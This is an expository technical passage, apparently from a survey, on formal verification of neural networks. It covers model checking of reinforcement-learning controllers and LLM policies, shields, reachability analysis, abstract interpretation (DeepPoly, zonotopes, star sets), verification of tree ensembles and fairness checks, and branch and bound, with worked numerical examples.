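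whiRL checks networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Its first version could find violations but could not prove that long runs were safe, so *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction.

One example is Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Each state contains statistics from Aurora's most recent decisions, such as the share of data lost. One safety property is that Aurora must not slow down when conditions are excellent. A liveness property is that it must eventually speed up if they stay excellent. The k-induction search may start from any state, even one that no real run reaches. If it finds no violation, the property holds for runs of any length. A violation that starts from an unreachable state doesn't show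 whether the property holds, so the tool has to try a larger k.

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used k-induction to try to prove that a simulated spacecraft docking with another eventually moves towards it. For every state, they looked for a k such that after k steps either the distance to the target or the speed had fallen by more than a fixed amount. Speed cannot be negative, so it cannot keep falling by that amount, and at some point the distance must fall.

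The original controller had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round. They therefore trained a new controller that was easier to verify. It had two layers of 20 ReLUs and fewer inputs, and was trained with a new reward for getting closer to the target.

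Mandal and colleagues considered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and divided the states into 71 regions. Marabou proved the property for all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes. The result does not prove that the spacecraft arrives, because it could start to approach and then stop getting closer. They left the proof of arrival to future work.

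### Software model checkers on network code

Bounded model checkers such as CBMC analyse C programs directly, so they can in principle check a network's code along with its arithmetic. NeuroCodeBench, a benchmark that Manino, Menezes and colleagues published in 2023, contains 32 networks in plain C with 607 safety properties. Software verifiers performed poorly on the larger networks and on functions from C's mathematical library, which many verifiers support only in part.

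*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* extended the benchmark to 912 examples and tested eight verifiers. On average, they solved 11% of the examples correctly and, more seriously, gave wrong answers for about 3%.

### Abstraction refinement by merging neurons

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier used abstraction refinement, but it simplified the activation function and kept every neuron. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz instead merged neurons to make the network smaller. The merged network's output is never lower than the original's, so any upper bound on its output also holds for the original.

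Two neurons can merge only if they are in the same layer and affect the output in the same way. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split each neuron into up to four copies. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value either always raises the output or always lowers it. When two copies that raise the output merge, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights.

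In the running example, p and q can merge because raising either one raises y. The rule requires non-negative inputs, so let u = x1 + 1 and v = x2 + 1, which both lie between 0 and 2. Then a = u + v − 2 and b = u − v. Taking the larger weight for each input and the larger constant gives a single neuron, max(0, u + v), with outgoing weight 2. Its output can reach 8, so the verifier reports a counterexample to y ≤ 3.5 at (1, 1). The original network returns 2 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Refinement splits the merged neuron, which restores the original network.

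With two neurons, merging gains nothing, but in a larger network many neurons can stay merged. The process always ends, because in the worst case it restores every neuron. Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without merging on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query:

| Queries | Solved with merging | Solved by Marabou alone | Median time on queries both solved |
|---|---|---|---|
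| 90 on two properties of the networks | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s with merging, 63,671 s without |
| 900 on local robustness | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s with merging, 15 s without |

Merging was usually much faster, but it timed out more often on the robustness queries. The speedup does not always come from a smaller network. For the first set of queries, the networks that gave the final answer averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the original, because the initial splitting had added so many.

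Neuron merging has since become part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis. The abstraction-based certificates described by Elboher and colleagues use CORA's version.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a vector of real numbers after each input item. A model checker cannot list all these vectors, but a small automaton may behave the same way as the network. For example, if a network reads zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is even, a two-state automaton can replace it, however many neurons the network has.

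In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) built such automata with L*, a classic learning algorithm. L* requires checking whether the network accepts given sequences, which they could do by running it, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network. Nobody can do the second check exactly for a large network, so the researchers compared the automaton with a coarse division of the network's vectors into groups, and refined the automaton or the groups whenever the two disagreed. This quickly revealed short sequences that some networks misclassified despite perfect test scores.

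A model checker can then verify temporal properties of the automaton. The results apply to the network only if the automaton and the network agree on every sequence, which this comparison does not prove.

### Probabilistic model checking of policies

Many environments are partly random, so it is useful to know how likely a bad outcome is. A Markov decision process describes such an environment as a set of states. In each state, the controller chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. A policy fixes the choice in every state, which leaves a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds probabilities to temporal logic. For example, P≥0.9(F survived) means "the patient survives with probability at least 0.9".

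*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a small example. In the initial state, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. From the second state, the patient survives with probability 0.8, so the total probability of survival under A is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment B leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, so the probability of survival under B is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The survival probability under any policy is therefore between 0.32 and 0.86.

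*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that connects reinforcement learning to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The tool builds a model from the initial state, running the policy once in each state it reaches and adding only the transitions that the chosen action allows. The size of the policy network therefore matters little, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) points out for a related method. But states and actions must be discrete, and the policy may use only the current state.

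Gross applied the tool to a model of sepsis treatment based on about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states and 25 actions, each combining a dose of fluids with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated that the best possible policy gives a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst gives 0.633. A trained network with four layers of 512 neurons also achieved 0.8751. Restricting the model to the network's choices cut the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045, although all 717 states remained reachable.

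The network's match with the best policy isn't surprising, because Gross first trained it to copy the optimal policy that Storm had computed. However, the analysis found that the most important input in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, so the network may be continuing earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition. The probabilities are exact for the model, but the model groups patients into clusters and uses records from 2001 to 2012. The model's creators warn against using it to guide treatment.

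### Shields

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and substitutes a safe one if the action is not in the set of safe actions for the current state. The guarantee depends only on the shield and the model from which the developers calculated the safe actions, however large or unpredictable the network is. Gross used a shield during training to replace every suboptimal treatment with an optimal one.

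*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents built on large language models. Developers write rules about the order of actions, and a tool called Agent-C translates them into logic. The tool then restricts the language model's output during generation so that the model cannot produce a forbidden action. In the benchmarks, the agents always followed the rules and caused no harm. Language models can also write the rules from a policy in ordinary English, but Agent-C cannot correct a rule that misstates the policy.

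*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and lists shielding and model checking as two of eight approaches. The review found little validation in real systems.

### Language models as policies and as Markov chains

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most specifications for language-model agents use temporal logic and that model checking is the most common underlying algorithm. But the random output of language models breaks the assumptions of classical model checking. One solution is to fix the random seed, and another is to include the probabilities in the model.

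Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, fixed the seed. They extended COOL-MC to describe each state in a prompt and convert the language model's answer into an action. Storm then calculated the probability of failure in three simple games, each of which they had modelled as a Markov decision process:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker on a frozen lake falls in | Trader goes bankrupt |
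|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | Timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's policy was safe on the lake, with a score of 0, because it reached only four squares, too few to get from the start to the goal. Checking a liveness property would have revealed this failure. All five language models are small and much weaker than current ones, so the experiment demonstrates the method more than it measures what language models can do. Each result applies only to one combination of prompt, seed, language model and rule for reading the answer.

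*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), by the same researchers, keeps the probabilities. Each state is a piece of text, and each transition adds one token (a word or part of a word). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible continuations of five tokens. The paper's tool, LLMChecker, therefore follows only the most likely tokens at each step, selecting them until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches k.

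One test used the opening "The player won because", with α = 0.8, k = 15 and five new tokens. For Mistral 7B, the resulting model still had up to 260,351 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability of text leaning towards male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms. These figures leave out a lot of possible text, because if each step keeps exactly 80% of the probability, five steps keep about 33%. A result of 0 would therefore not prove that the language model never produces such text.

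### Reachable sets for closed loops

In the running example, the gaps between the 25 points disappear if we divide the square into 16 cells with sides of 0.5 and compute upper bounds for p and q on each cell. In the worst cells, these bounds add up to 2.5, which proves y ≤ 2.5 for every input.

Reachability analysis extends this idea to systems that run over time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines such a system by its initial states, equations of motion, neural controller and number of time steps, along with a goal and a set of unsafe states for each step. A typical analysis works like this:

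1. Start with a set that contains every initial state.
2. Compute a set that contains every output of the network for those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

The sets are over-approximations, so they may contain states that the system never reaches, and the errors can grow from step to step. In the loop built from the running example, x1 starts between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Treating x1 and y as independent gives a range of −1 to 1 for the next x1, but the true range is −0.5 to 0. Another step gives −2 to 1, so the analysis can no longer prove x1 ≥ −1. The bounds on y were exact, so the error comes entirely from ignoring the relationship between x1 and y.

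Tools therefore use shapes that preserve these relationships, such as zonotopes and star sets. CORA and NNV both support closed loops. NNV's closed-loop analysis dates from its first version and handles linear and nonlinear equations of motion, in discrete or continuous time. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, whose new features mostly concern other problems, such as video and errors in a network's weights. *Closing the Loop* uses branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller cases.

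Reachability analysis can still fail on fairly small systems. Mandal and colleagues tried it on the docking spacecraft but could not find a sequence of sets that led into the docking area. They also divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could lead to the second. A graph without loops would have proved that the spacecraft cannot circle forever, but they still found loops after making the cells smaller. The spacecraft may not be able to follow such a loop, because one arrow can end at a different point in a cell from where the next arrow starts.

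A certificate function V avoided the problem by making it unnecessary to follow whole runs. V assigns a number to every state and must meet four conditions:

- It is at most β in every initial state.
- It is at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, each step lowers it by at least ε.
- It never falls below a fixed number γ.

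V starts at β or lower and keeps falling, so it can never reach α, and the system never enters an unsafe state. V also cannot keep falling forever, so the system must reach the goal. Each condition involves at most one time step, so a network verifier can check it without chaining copies of the network. With this method, Mandal and colleagues proved safety and arrival for the docking problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check similar conditions with α,β-CROWN, which computes the necessary bounds on a graphics card.

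## Static analysis by abstract interpretation

A static analyser examines a program without running it. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a theory for building static analysers that cover every possible run. Such an analyser carries out the program's steps on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. Reachability analysis does the same for a controller and the system it steers. Astrée, an industrial analyser built on the theory, checks C code for errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. Urban and Miné report that it handles avionics programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

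### Concrete and abstract semantics

The theory starts from a concrete semantics, a mathematical definition of everything the program can do. The designer of an analyser then simplifies it in stages until a computer can calculate the result:

- The trace semantics contains every possible run as a sequence of states.
- The state semantics keeps only the set of states that can occur at each line. It forgets their order, so it cannot settle temporal properties, but it still shows whether a bad state can occur.
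- The interval semantics keeps only the smallest and largest value of each variable at each line. If a variable can be 1, 3 or 6, the analyser records "1 to 6" and can no longer rule out 4.

An abstract domain is the type of set description the analyser uses, such as intervals. The concretisation function γ maps a description to the set of values it stands for, so γ([1, 6]) is the set of all numbers from 1 to 6. As in reachability analysis, the analyser's result is an over-approximation.

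For each kind of program step f, the designer writes an abstract version f# that works on descriptions. It must satisfy a soundness condition for every description d:

```
f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(f#(d))
```

Here f(γ(d)) is the set of results that f gives for the values in γ(d). The condition requires the abstract result to cover all of them. If each step satisfies it, so does any sequence of steps. The designer therefore proves soundness once for each kind of step, and users don't have to prove anything about their own programs. The proofs are usually on paper, so they may contain mistakes, and so may the analyser's code. For the analyser Verasco, the developers wrote the proofs in a proof assistant instead, which took a lot of effort.

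Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, compare three domains on the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). A box gives each variable its own interval. A zonotope is a symmetric shape that consists of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. A polyhedron is any set that linear inequalities can describe. Suppose the program computes 2·x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 2 for the four points:

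| Domain | Whole-number points in the description | Range of 2·x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 |

The result is at least −2, but the box cannot prove it. The other two domains can, though they need more computation per step. Designers often combine domains to balance precision against computation, and Astrée uses more than 40.

### Widening for loops

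A loop can make the analysis run for a long time. Suppose a counter i starts at 0 and grows by 1 while i < 1000. An interval analyser finds the range 0 to 0 before the first pass, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and needs a thousand rounds to finish. If the loop has no limit, the analysis never ends.

Widening solves this by extrapolating how the ranges grow. When the upper bound keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity. Another round leaves the range "0 or more" unchanged, so it is a loop invariant. One further round applies the condition i < 1000 and tightens the range to 0 to 1000. The analyser has found an invariant that the user would have to write in deductive verification. Widening always makes the analysis stop, but the extrapolated ranges may be too coarse to prove the property.

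A feed-forward network has no loops, so its analysis needs no widening and takes a single pass from inputs to outputs. Only the affine maps and activation functions need abstract versions. Gehr and colleagues show that convolutional layers are affine maps followed by ReLUs, and that max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group, also consists of affine maps chosen by simple comparisons. Zonotopes and polyhedra represent affine maps exactly, so they lose precision only at the activation functions. Intervals also lose precision at the affine maps.

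### The running example in three domains

With intervals, a and b both range from −2 to 2, p and q from 0 to 2, and y from 0 to 4. As with CoVeNN's contracts, separate bounds on a and b do not show that both depend on the same inputs.

A zonotope keeps this information. Let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are symbols that can take any value from −1 to 1. Then a = e1 + e2 and b = e1 − e2. A zonotope cannot follow the bend in a ReLU, so the analysis encloses its graph between two parallel lines, p = a/2 and p = a/2 + 1. A new symbol e3, also between −1 and 1, gives the position between the lines, and e4 does the same for q:

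```
p = a/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
q = b/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2
```

The symbol e2 has cancelled out, and the remaining terms put y between −1 and 3. The lower bound is loose because y is never negative, but it is still correct.

The third domain gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. The tools DeepPoly and CROWN both work this way. For the two ReLUs, the bounds are 0 ≤ p ≤ a/2 + 1 and 0 ≤ q ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding them gives:

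```
y = p + q ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The lower bound is 0. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduce DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* with an example network that begins with these same neurons, and they get the same range.

| Domain | Range of y | y ≤ 3.5 | y ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | Not proved | Not proved |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | Proved | Not proved |
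| Linear bounds | 0 to 3 | Proved | Not proved |

All three domains raise a false alarm on y ≤ 2.5, which a verifier can remove by splitting the problem into cases. None of them proves the false claim y ≤ 1.5, but they don't produce a counterexample to it either.

The choice of domain also affects how much local robustness the analysis can prove. Around the input (0.7, 0), the answer stays "high" as long as y is at least 1. If x1 and x2 can each change by up to r, both a and b are at least 0.7 − 2r, so intervals give y ≥ 1.4 − 4r and prove robustness up to r = 0.1. Linear bounds treat the two active ReLUs exactly, so they give y = 2·x1 ≥ 1.4 − 2r and prove robustness up to r = 0.2, which is the true limit.

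### Linear bounds for any ReLU

Suppose a ReLU has input a, which lies between l and u, and output p. If l ≥ 0, then p = a, and if u ≤ 0, then p = 0. The analysis is exact in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and the analysis needs one line above its graph and one below to bound p.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

```
p ≤ u·(a − l) / (u − l)
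```

This is sound on both sides of the bend. If a ≤ 0, then p = 0, and the right-hand side is not negative because a ≥ l. If a > 0, then p = a, and the inequality simplifies to a ≤ u. With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is a/2 + 1, as in the running example.

For the lower line, the bound p ≥ λ·a is sound for every λ from 0 to 1, because λ·a is at most 0 when a is negative and at most a when a is positive. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for λ = 1, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise.

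In the running example, the areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses λ = 0. With λ = 1, the lower bound on y would be a + b = 2·x1, which can fall to −2. Choosing the smallest area for each ReLU is a rule of thumb and doesn't always give the best bound on the output.

Keeping both lower lines, p ≥ 0 and p ≥ a, would be more precise, but a neuron that adds k unstable ReLUs would then have 2ᵏ possible lower bounds. Planet's triangles include both lines, and Planet needs a linear programming solver to work with them.

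Smooth activation functions such as tanh get linear bounds in a similar way, with slopes computed from the function's values or derivatives at l and u.

### Back-substitution

After the linear bounds are in place, the analysis uses back-substitution to turn them into numbers. It goes back through the network one layer at a time and inserts numbers only at the inputs. Inserting the known ranges of the previous layer instead would give p + q ≤ 2 + 2 = 4 in the running example, which is no better than the bound from intervals.

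*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how DeepPoly, which it calls one of the most widely used tools of its kind, chooses the bounds. To find a lower bound, the analysis replaces positively weighted neurons with their linear lower bounds and negatively weighted neurons with their linear upper bounds. For an upper bound, it does the opposite. Terms from the same input can then cancel, as x2 does in x1 + x2 + x1 − x2.

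Singh and colleagues add a second layer to the running example to show why this matters:

```
r = max(0, p + q)
s = max(0, p - q)
o1 = r + s + 1
o2 = s
```

The goal is to prove that o1 is always greater than o2. Back-substitution gives a range of 1 to 5.5 for o1 and 0 to 2 for o2. Subtracting these ranges gives −1 to 5.5, which includes negative values and so doesn't prove the property. If the analysis treats o1 − o2 as a new neuron and substitutes backwards from there, s cancels and leaves r + 1, which lies between 1 and 4, so o1 is always greater than o2. Robustness proofs use the same method to bound the difference between the scores of two classes directly.

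At the inputs, a short formula gives the final number. Suppose the upper bound has become w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + c, and each input may differ by up to ε from its value in an example x0. The largest possible value is

```
w1·x0_1 + … + wn·x0_n + c + ε·(|w1| + … + |wn|)
```

The maximum of x1 + 2 on the square around (0, 0) with ε = 1 is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) generalizes this calculation to other ways of measuring distance and uses the resulting bounds to find which neurons are stable.

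Back-substitution is the slowest part of DeepPoly. For one neuron in a network with L layers of at most n neurons, the time grows in proportion to n²·L. Users can save time by stopping a few layers back and inserting the known ranges there. In an example from *Static Analysis for Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024), inserting the ranges immediately gives one neuron a range of 0 to 5. Going back one, two and three steps gives 2 to 5.5, 1 to 5 and 2 to 5, respectively. Because a longer substitution can loosen one of the bounds, a tool can gain precision by keeping the tightest lower and upper bounds from all the steps.

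### From AI2 to DeepPoly

AI2 was the first verifier to apply abstract interpretation to the robustness of neural networks. It used existing general-purpose domains, including zonotopes. At each ReLU, it split the zonotope into a positive and a negative part, set the negative part to 0 and merged them into a new zonotope. It could also postpone merging and carry up to 64 zonotopes.

Gehr and colleagues tested it on image classifiers with up to 53,000 neurons. They allowed the brightest pixels of an image to become brighter, with six different limits on how much, for ten images from each dataset. This gave 60 properties per network. For a digit-recognition network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the results were:

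| Method | Properties proved out of 60 |
|---|---|
| AI2 with intervals | 11 |
| AI2 with one zonotope | 43 |
| AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes | 45 |
| Reluplex, one hour per property | 0 |

Reluplex found counterexamples to some of the other properties, which AI2 cannot do. With single zonotopes, AI2 took less than ten seconds per property on average for the fully connected digit networks and finished within an hour on the largest convolutional network. With polyhedra, it took several days even for the smallest networks.

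AI2 could also compare defences against attacks. Over 20 images, it proved an undefended network safe against a standard attack up to an average strength of 0.026, and a network with strong adversarial training up to 0.209. These proofs cover only changes in the single direction that the attack computes for each image, not every change of that size.

The next tools replaced AI2's general-purpose ReLU step with rules designed for networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which encloses each unstable ReLU between parallel lines, as in the zonotope calculation above. DeepPoly, which followed in 2019, was faster and more precise than AI2 and DeepZ on the small digit-recognition network that Singh and colleagues used to compare them. DeepZ and DeepPoly also round every calculation outwards, so their bounds allow for floating-point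 errors.

| Tool | Year | Largest network tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | 2018 | 53,000 neurons | Up to an hour |
| DeepZ | 2018 | 88,500 neurons | 133 seconds on average |
| DeepPoly | 2019 | 88,500 neurons | Generally less than DeepZ |
| kPoly | 2019 | 107,496 neurons | Under 8 minutes on average |
| DeepPoly on a graphics card | 2020 | 967,000 neurons | Up to 170 times faster than the original |

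The times come from different machines and different sets of properties, so they show the general trend rather than an exact ranking. The 133 seconds, for example, is for a network on which DeepZ proved 97% of the properties when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes the GPU version, which focuses on speeding up back-substitution.

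Singh and colleagues also combined DeepPoly with an analysis of ordinary code. To prove that a classifier is robust when an image rotates, they first ran an interval analysis on the rotation algorithm. This gave a range for each pixel over all the allowed angles, which DeepPoly used as its input region. Over a wide range of angles the pixel ranges became too loose, so the team divided the angles into small intervals and proved robustness on each one separately.

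Current tools still use these domains. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, analyses networks with intervals, zonotopes and similar domains, and finished third in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues also describe ACT, an entrant that detects bugs in its analyser by checking whether sampled runs produce values outside its abstract bounds.

### The same bounds from optimisation

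Other researchers arrived at nearly the same computation from optimisation. They wanted a distance around an example within which no input changes the network's decision. Replacing each ReLU with a triangle turns this into a linear program, but the program has a variable for every ReLU, so it is slow to solve for large networks.

Fast-Lin (2018) computes linear bounds layer by layer, without a solver. Its distances were within a factor of two or three of the exact ones from Reluplex, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Like DeepZ, it bounds each ReLU between parallel lines, and Singh and colleagues point out that the two methods have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks.

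CROWN, also from 2018, extends Fast-Lin to other activation functions and lets the lower line's slope differ from the upper line's. Urban and Miné report that its bounds were 19–20% better than Fast-Lin's and took less than twice as long to compute. For ReLUs, CROWN can choose between λ = 0 and λ = 1 by the same rule as DeepPoly, so both give the range 0 to 3 in the running example.

Abstract interpretation can also be described as a form of optimisation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes DeepPoly's back-substitution as a fast, approximate way to solve linear programs. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how their developers justify the bounds. In abstract interpretation, they prove that each abstract step is sound. In optimisation, they prove that the answer to an easier problem bounds the answer to the original.

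The optimisation view did lead to tools that adjust λ for each ReLU to get the best final bound, which they can do because every λ from 0 to 1 is sound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does this by gradient ascent on a graphics card. Its bounding library also covers recurrent networks and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

### Bounds on several neurons together

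Adjusting λ cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 in the running example. It changes only the lower lines, so the upper bound stays at 3. The remaining error comes from treating p and q separately. For any number a, 2·max(0, a) − a equals |a|. The upper bound p ≤ a/2 + 1 is therefore the same as |a| ≤ 2, and the bound on q is the same as |b| ≤ 2. Together, these bounds allow |a| + |b| to reach 4.

In fact, |a| + |b| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it never exceeds 2. This gives a bound that involves both ReLUs:

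```
2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2
y = p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2
```

The new upper bound is exact and proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting any ReLU into cases. Urban reproduces the joint inequality from the 2019 paper that introduced k-ReLU, a method for bounding k ReLUs together. kPoly combines this method with DeepPoly.

Computing joint bounds takes a lot of computation because there are many possible groups of neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute them for only two or three neurons in one layer. They choose the neurons whose separate bounds seem to cause the most uncertainty in the output, using a score adapted from methods that decide where to split a problem. They consider four combinations of signs in the joint bound for two neurons and 20 for three. DeepPoly computes the bounds for the rest of the network.

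In one small example, the output must not be negative. DeepPoly gives a range of −0.15 to 40.1, which narrowly fails to prove this. Bounding two ReLUs jointly tightens the range to 0.1 to 26.1, which proves it.

They added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries about digit-recognition networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query:

| Bounds before the search starts | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
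|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The largest gain was on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where Marabou solved 98 of 100 queries instead of 33. On many easy queries, the extra bounds only added time. On one network that contained multiplications, the partial method solved 29 of 36 queries, while joint bounds for nearly all neurons solved all 36. All the networks were small, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works at the sizes that DeepPoly can handle.

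### Star sets

A star set is like a zonotope, but the multipliers of its vectors can be limited by any linear constraints instead of only having to lie between −1 and 1. It can represent any bounded polyhedron. Affine maps are fast because they change only the centre and the vectors, and cutting the set in two only adds a constraint to each half.

Star sets can give exact results. In the running example, the analysis starts with one star set for the square and cuts it at a = 0 and b = 0 into four sets, one for each combination of signs. Their outputs together cover exactly 0 to 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5, but the number of sets can double at every unstable ReLU. The approximate version keeps a single star set and adds Planet's triangle for each unstable ReLU, which gives an output range of 0 to 3.

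Urban and Miné report that the exact version was about 19 times as fast as Reluplex on average on the ACAS Xu networks, and the approximate version about 118 times as fast. NNV uses both versions. nnenum, which builds on the exact version, verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

### Tree ensembles

Intervals are the least precise domain for neural networks, but they can be exact for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as x1 ≤ 0.5 until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Each test usually compares one input variable with a constant, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. If the region under study is also a box, the analyser only has to check whether the two boxes overlap.

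*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a tool that uses abstract interpretation to verify random forests and gradient boosted trees, which combine the answers of many trees. Silva can give complete answers for standard perturbations and return concrete counterexamples.

Combining trees brings back the problem of lost dependencies. Suppose one tree returns 1 if x1 > 0 and 0 otherwise, and a second tree returns 1 if x1 ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Their sum is always 1, but analysing them separately gives a range of 0 to 2. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains that Silva treats the whole forest as one large tree, in which each leaf of one tree leads to the root of the next. A path through this large tree keeps the constraints from all the earlier trees, so the result is exact.

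For 101 trees with 64 leaves each, the large tree can have up to 64¹⁰¹ leaves, although most of these would combine leaves that contradict each other. Silva uses several shortcuts to limit the search, but exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-complete. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) finds that Silva can run out of time on ensembles of 101 trees with a depth of 6. Similar ensembles trained with a special method took less than a second per image to verify.

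*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* uses Silva to check individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people the same way. Individual fairness is a form of local robustness in which the region around a person contains everyone who counts as similar to them.

### Fairness by forward and backward analysis

Libra, a tool by Urban and others, checks a neural network's fairness over the whole input space instead of only around one person's inputs. The user marks some inputs as sensitive, such as age or sex. The network is fair if changing only the sensitive inputs never changes its decision.

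In the running example, let x2 be the sensitive input, and let the decision again be "high" if y ≥ 1. If x1 is at least 0.5, then y is at least 1 for every x2, so the decision is always "high". If x1 is negative, the decision is always "low". For x1 from 0 up to 0.5, the decision depends on x2. At x1 = 0.2, for instance, x2 = 0 gives y = 0.4 and "low", while x2 = 1 gives y = 1.2 and "high". The network is therefore biased for a quarter of the values of x1.

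Libra finds such regions in two passes:

1. The forward pass divides the input space into parts and analyses each one with a cheap domain, such as intervals or DeepPoly. This shows which ReLUs are stable in each part. Libra then groups the parts that have the same pattern of active and inactive ReLUs.
2. The backward pass starts from each possible decision and uses polyhedra to work out which inputs lead to it. If the same non-sensitive inputs can lead to two different decisions, that part of the input space may be biased.

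In the running example, the backward pass finds that "high" is possible for x1 ≥ 0 and "low" for x1 < 0.5. The two ranges overlap between 0 and 0.5, which is exactly the biased region.

Polyhedra were too slow for AI2, but Libra can use them because its forward pass has already determined whether most ReLUs are active or inactive, and one backward analysis covers all parts of the input space that share an activation pattern. Urban and Miné describe tests on data about income, credit and criminal reoffending. The analysis could take a few days on the full input space of a network with only 20 hidden neurons, but it took about three hours on a fraction of the input space of a network with 1,280. The running time thus depended more on the size of the input region than on the size of the network.

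## Branch and bound, and the competition record

Bounds from abstract interpretation are sound but incomplete. In the running example, the linear bounds show only that y ≤ 3, so they cannot prove y ≤ 2.5. Branch and bound removes false alarms like this one by splitting the problem into cases, since the bounds are usually tighter on each case than on the whole.

### From bounds to a complete verifier

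The method keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input region. To prove y ≤ c, it repeats three steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute an upper bound on y. If the bound is at most c, the case is proved.
2. If not, search the case for an actual input with y > c. Any such input is a counterexample, and the claim is false.
3. If the search finds nothing, split the case in two and put both parts on the list.

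An empty list means that the claim is true. For y ≤ 2.5, the method could split the first ReLU and then the second:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on the sign of a |
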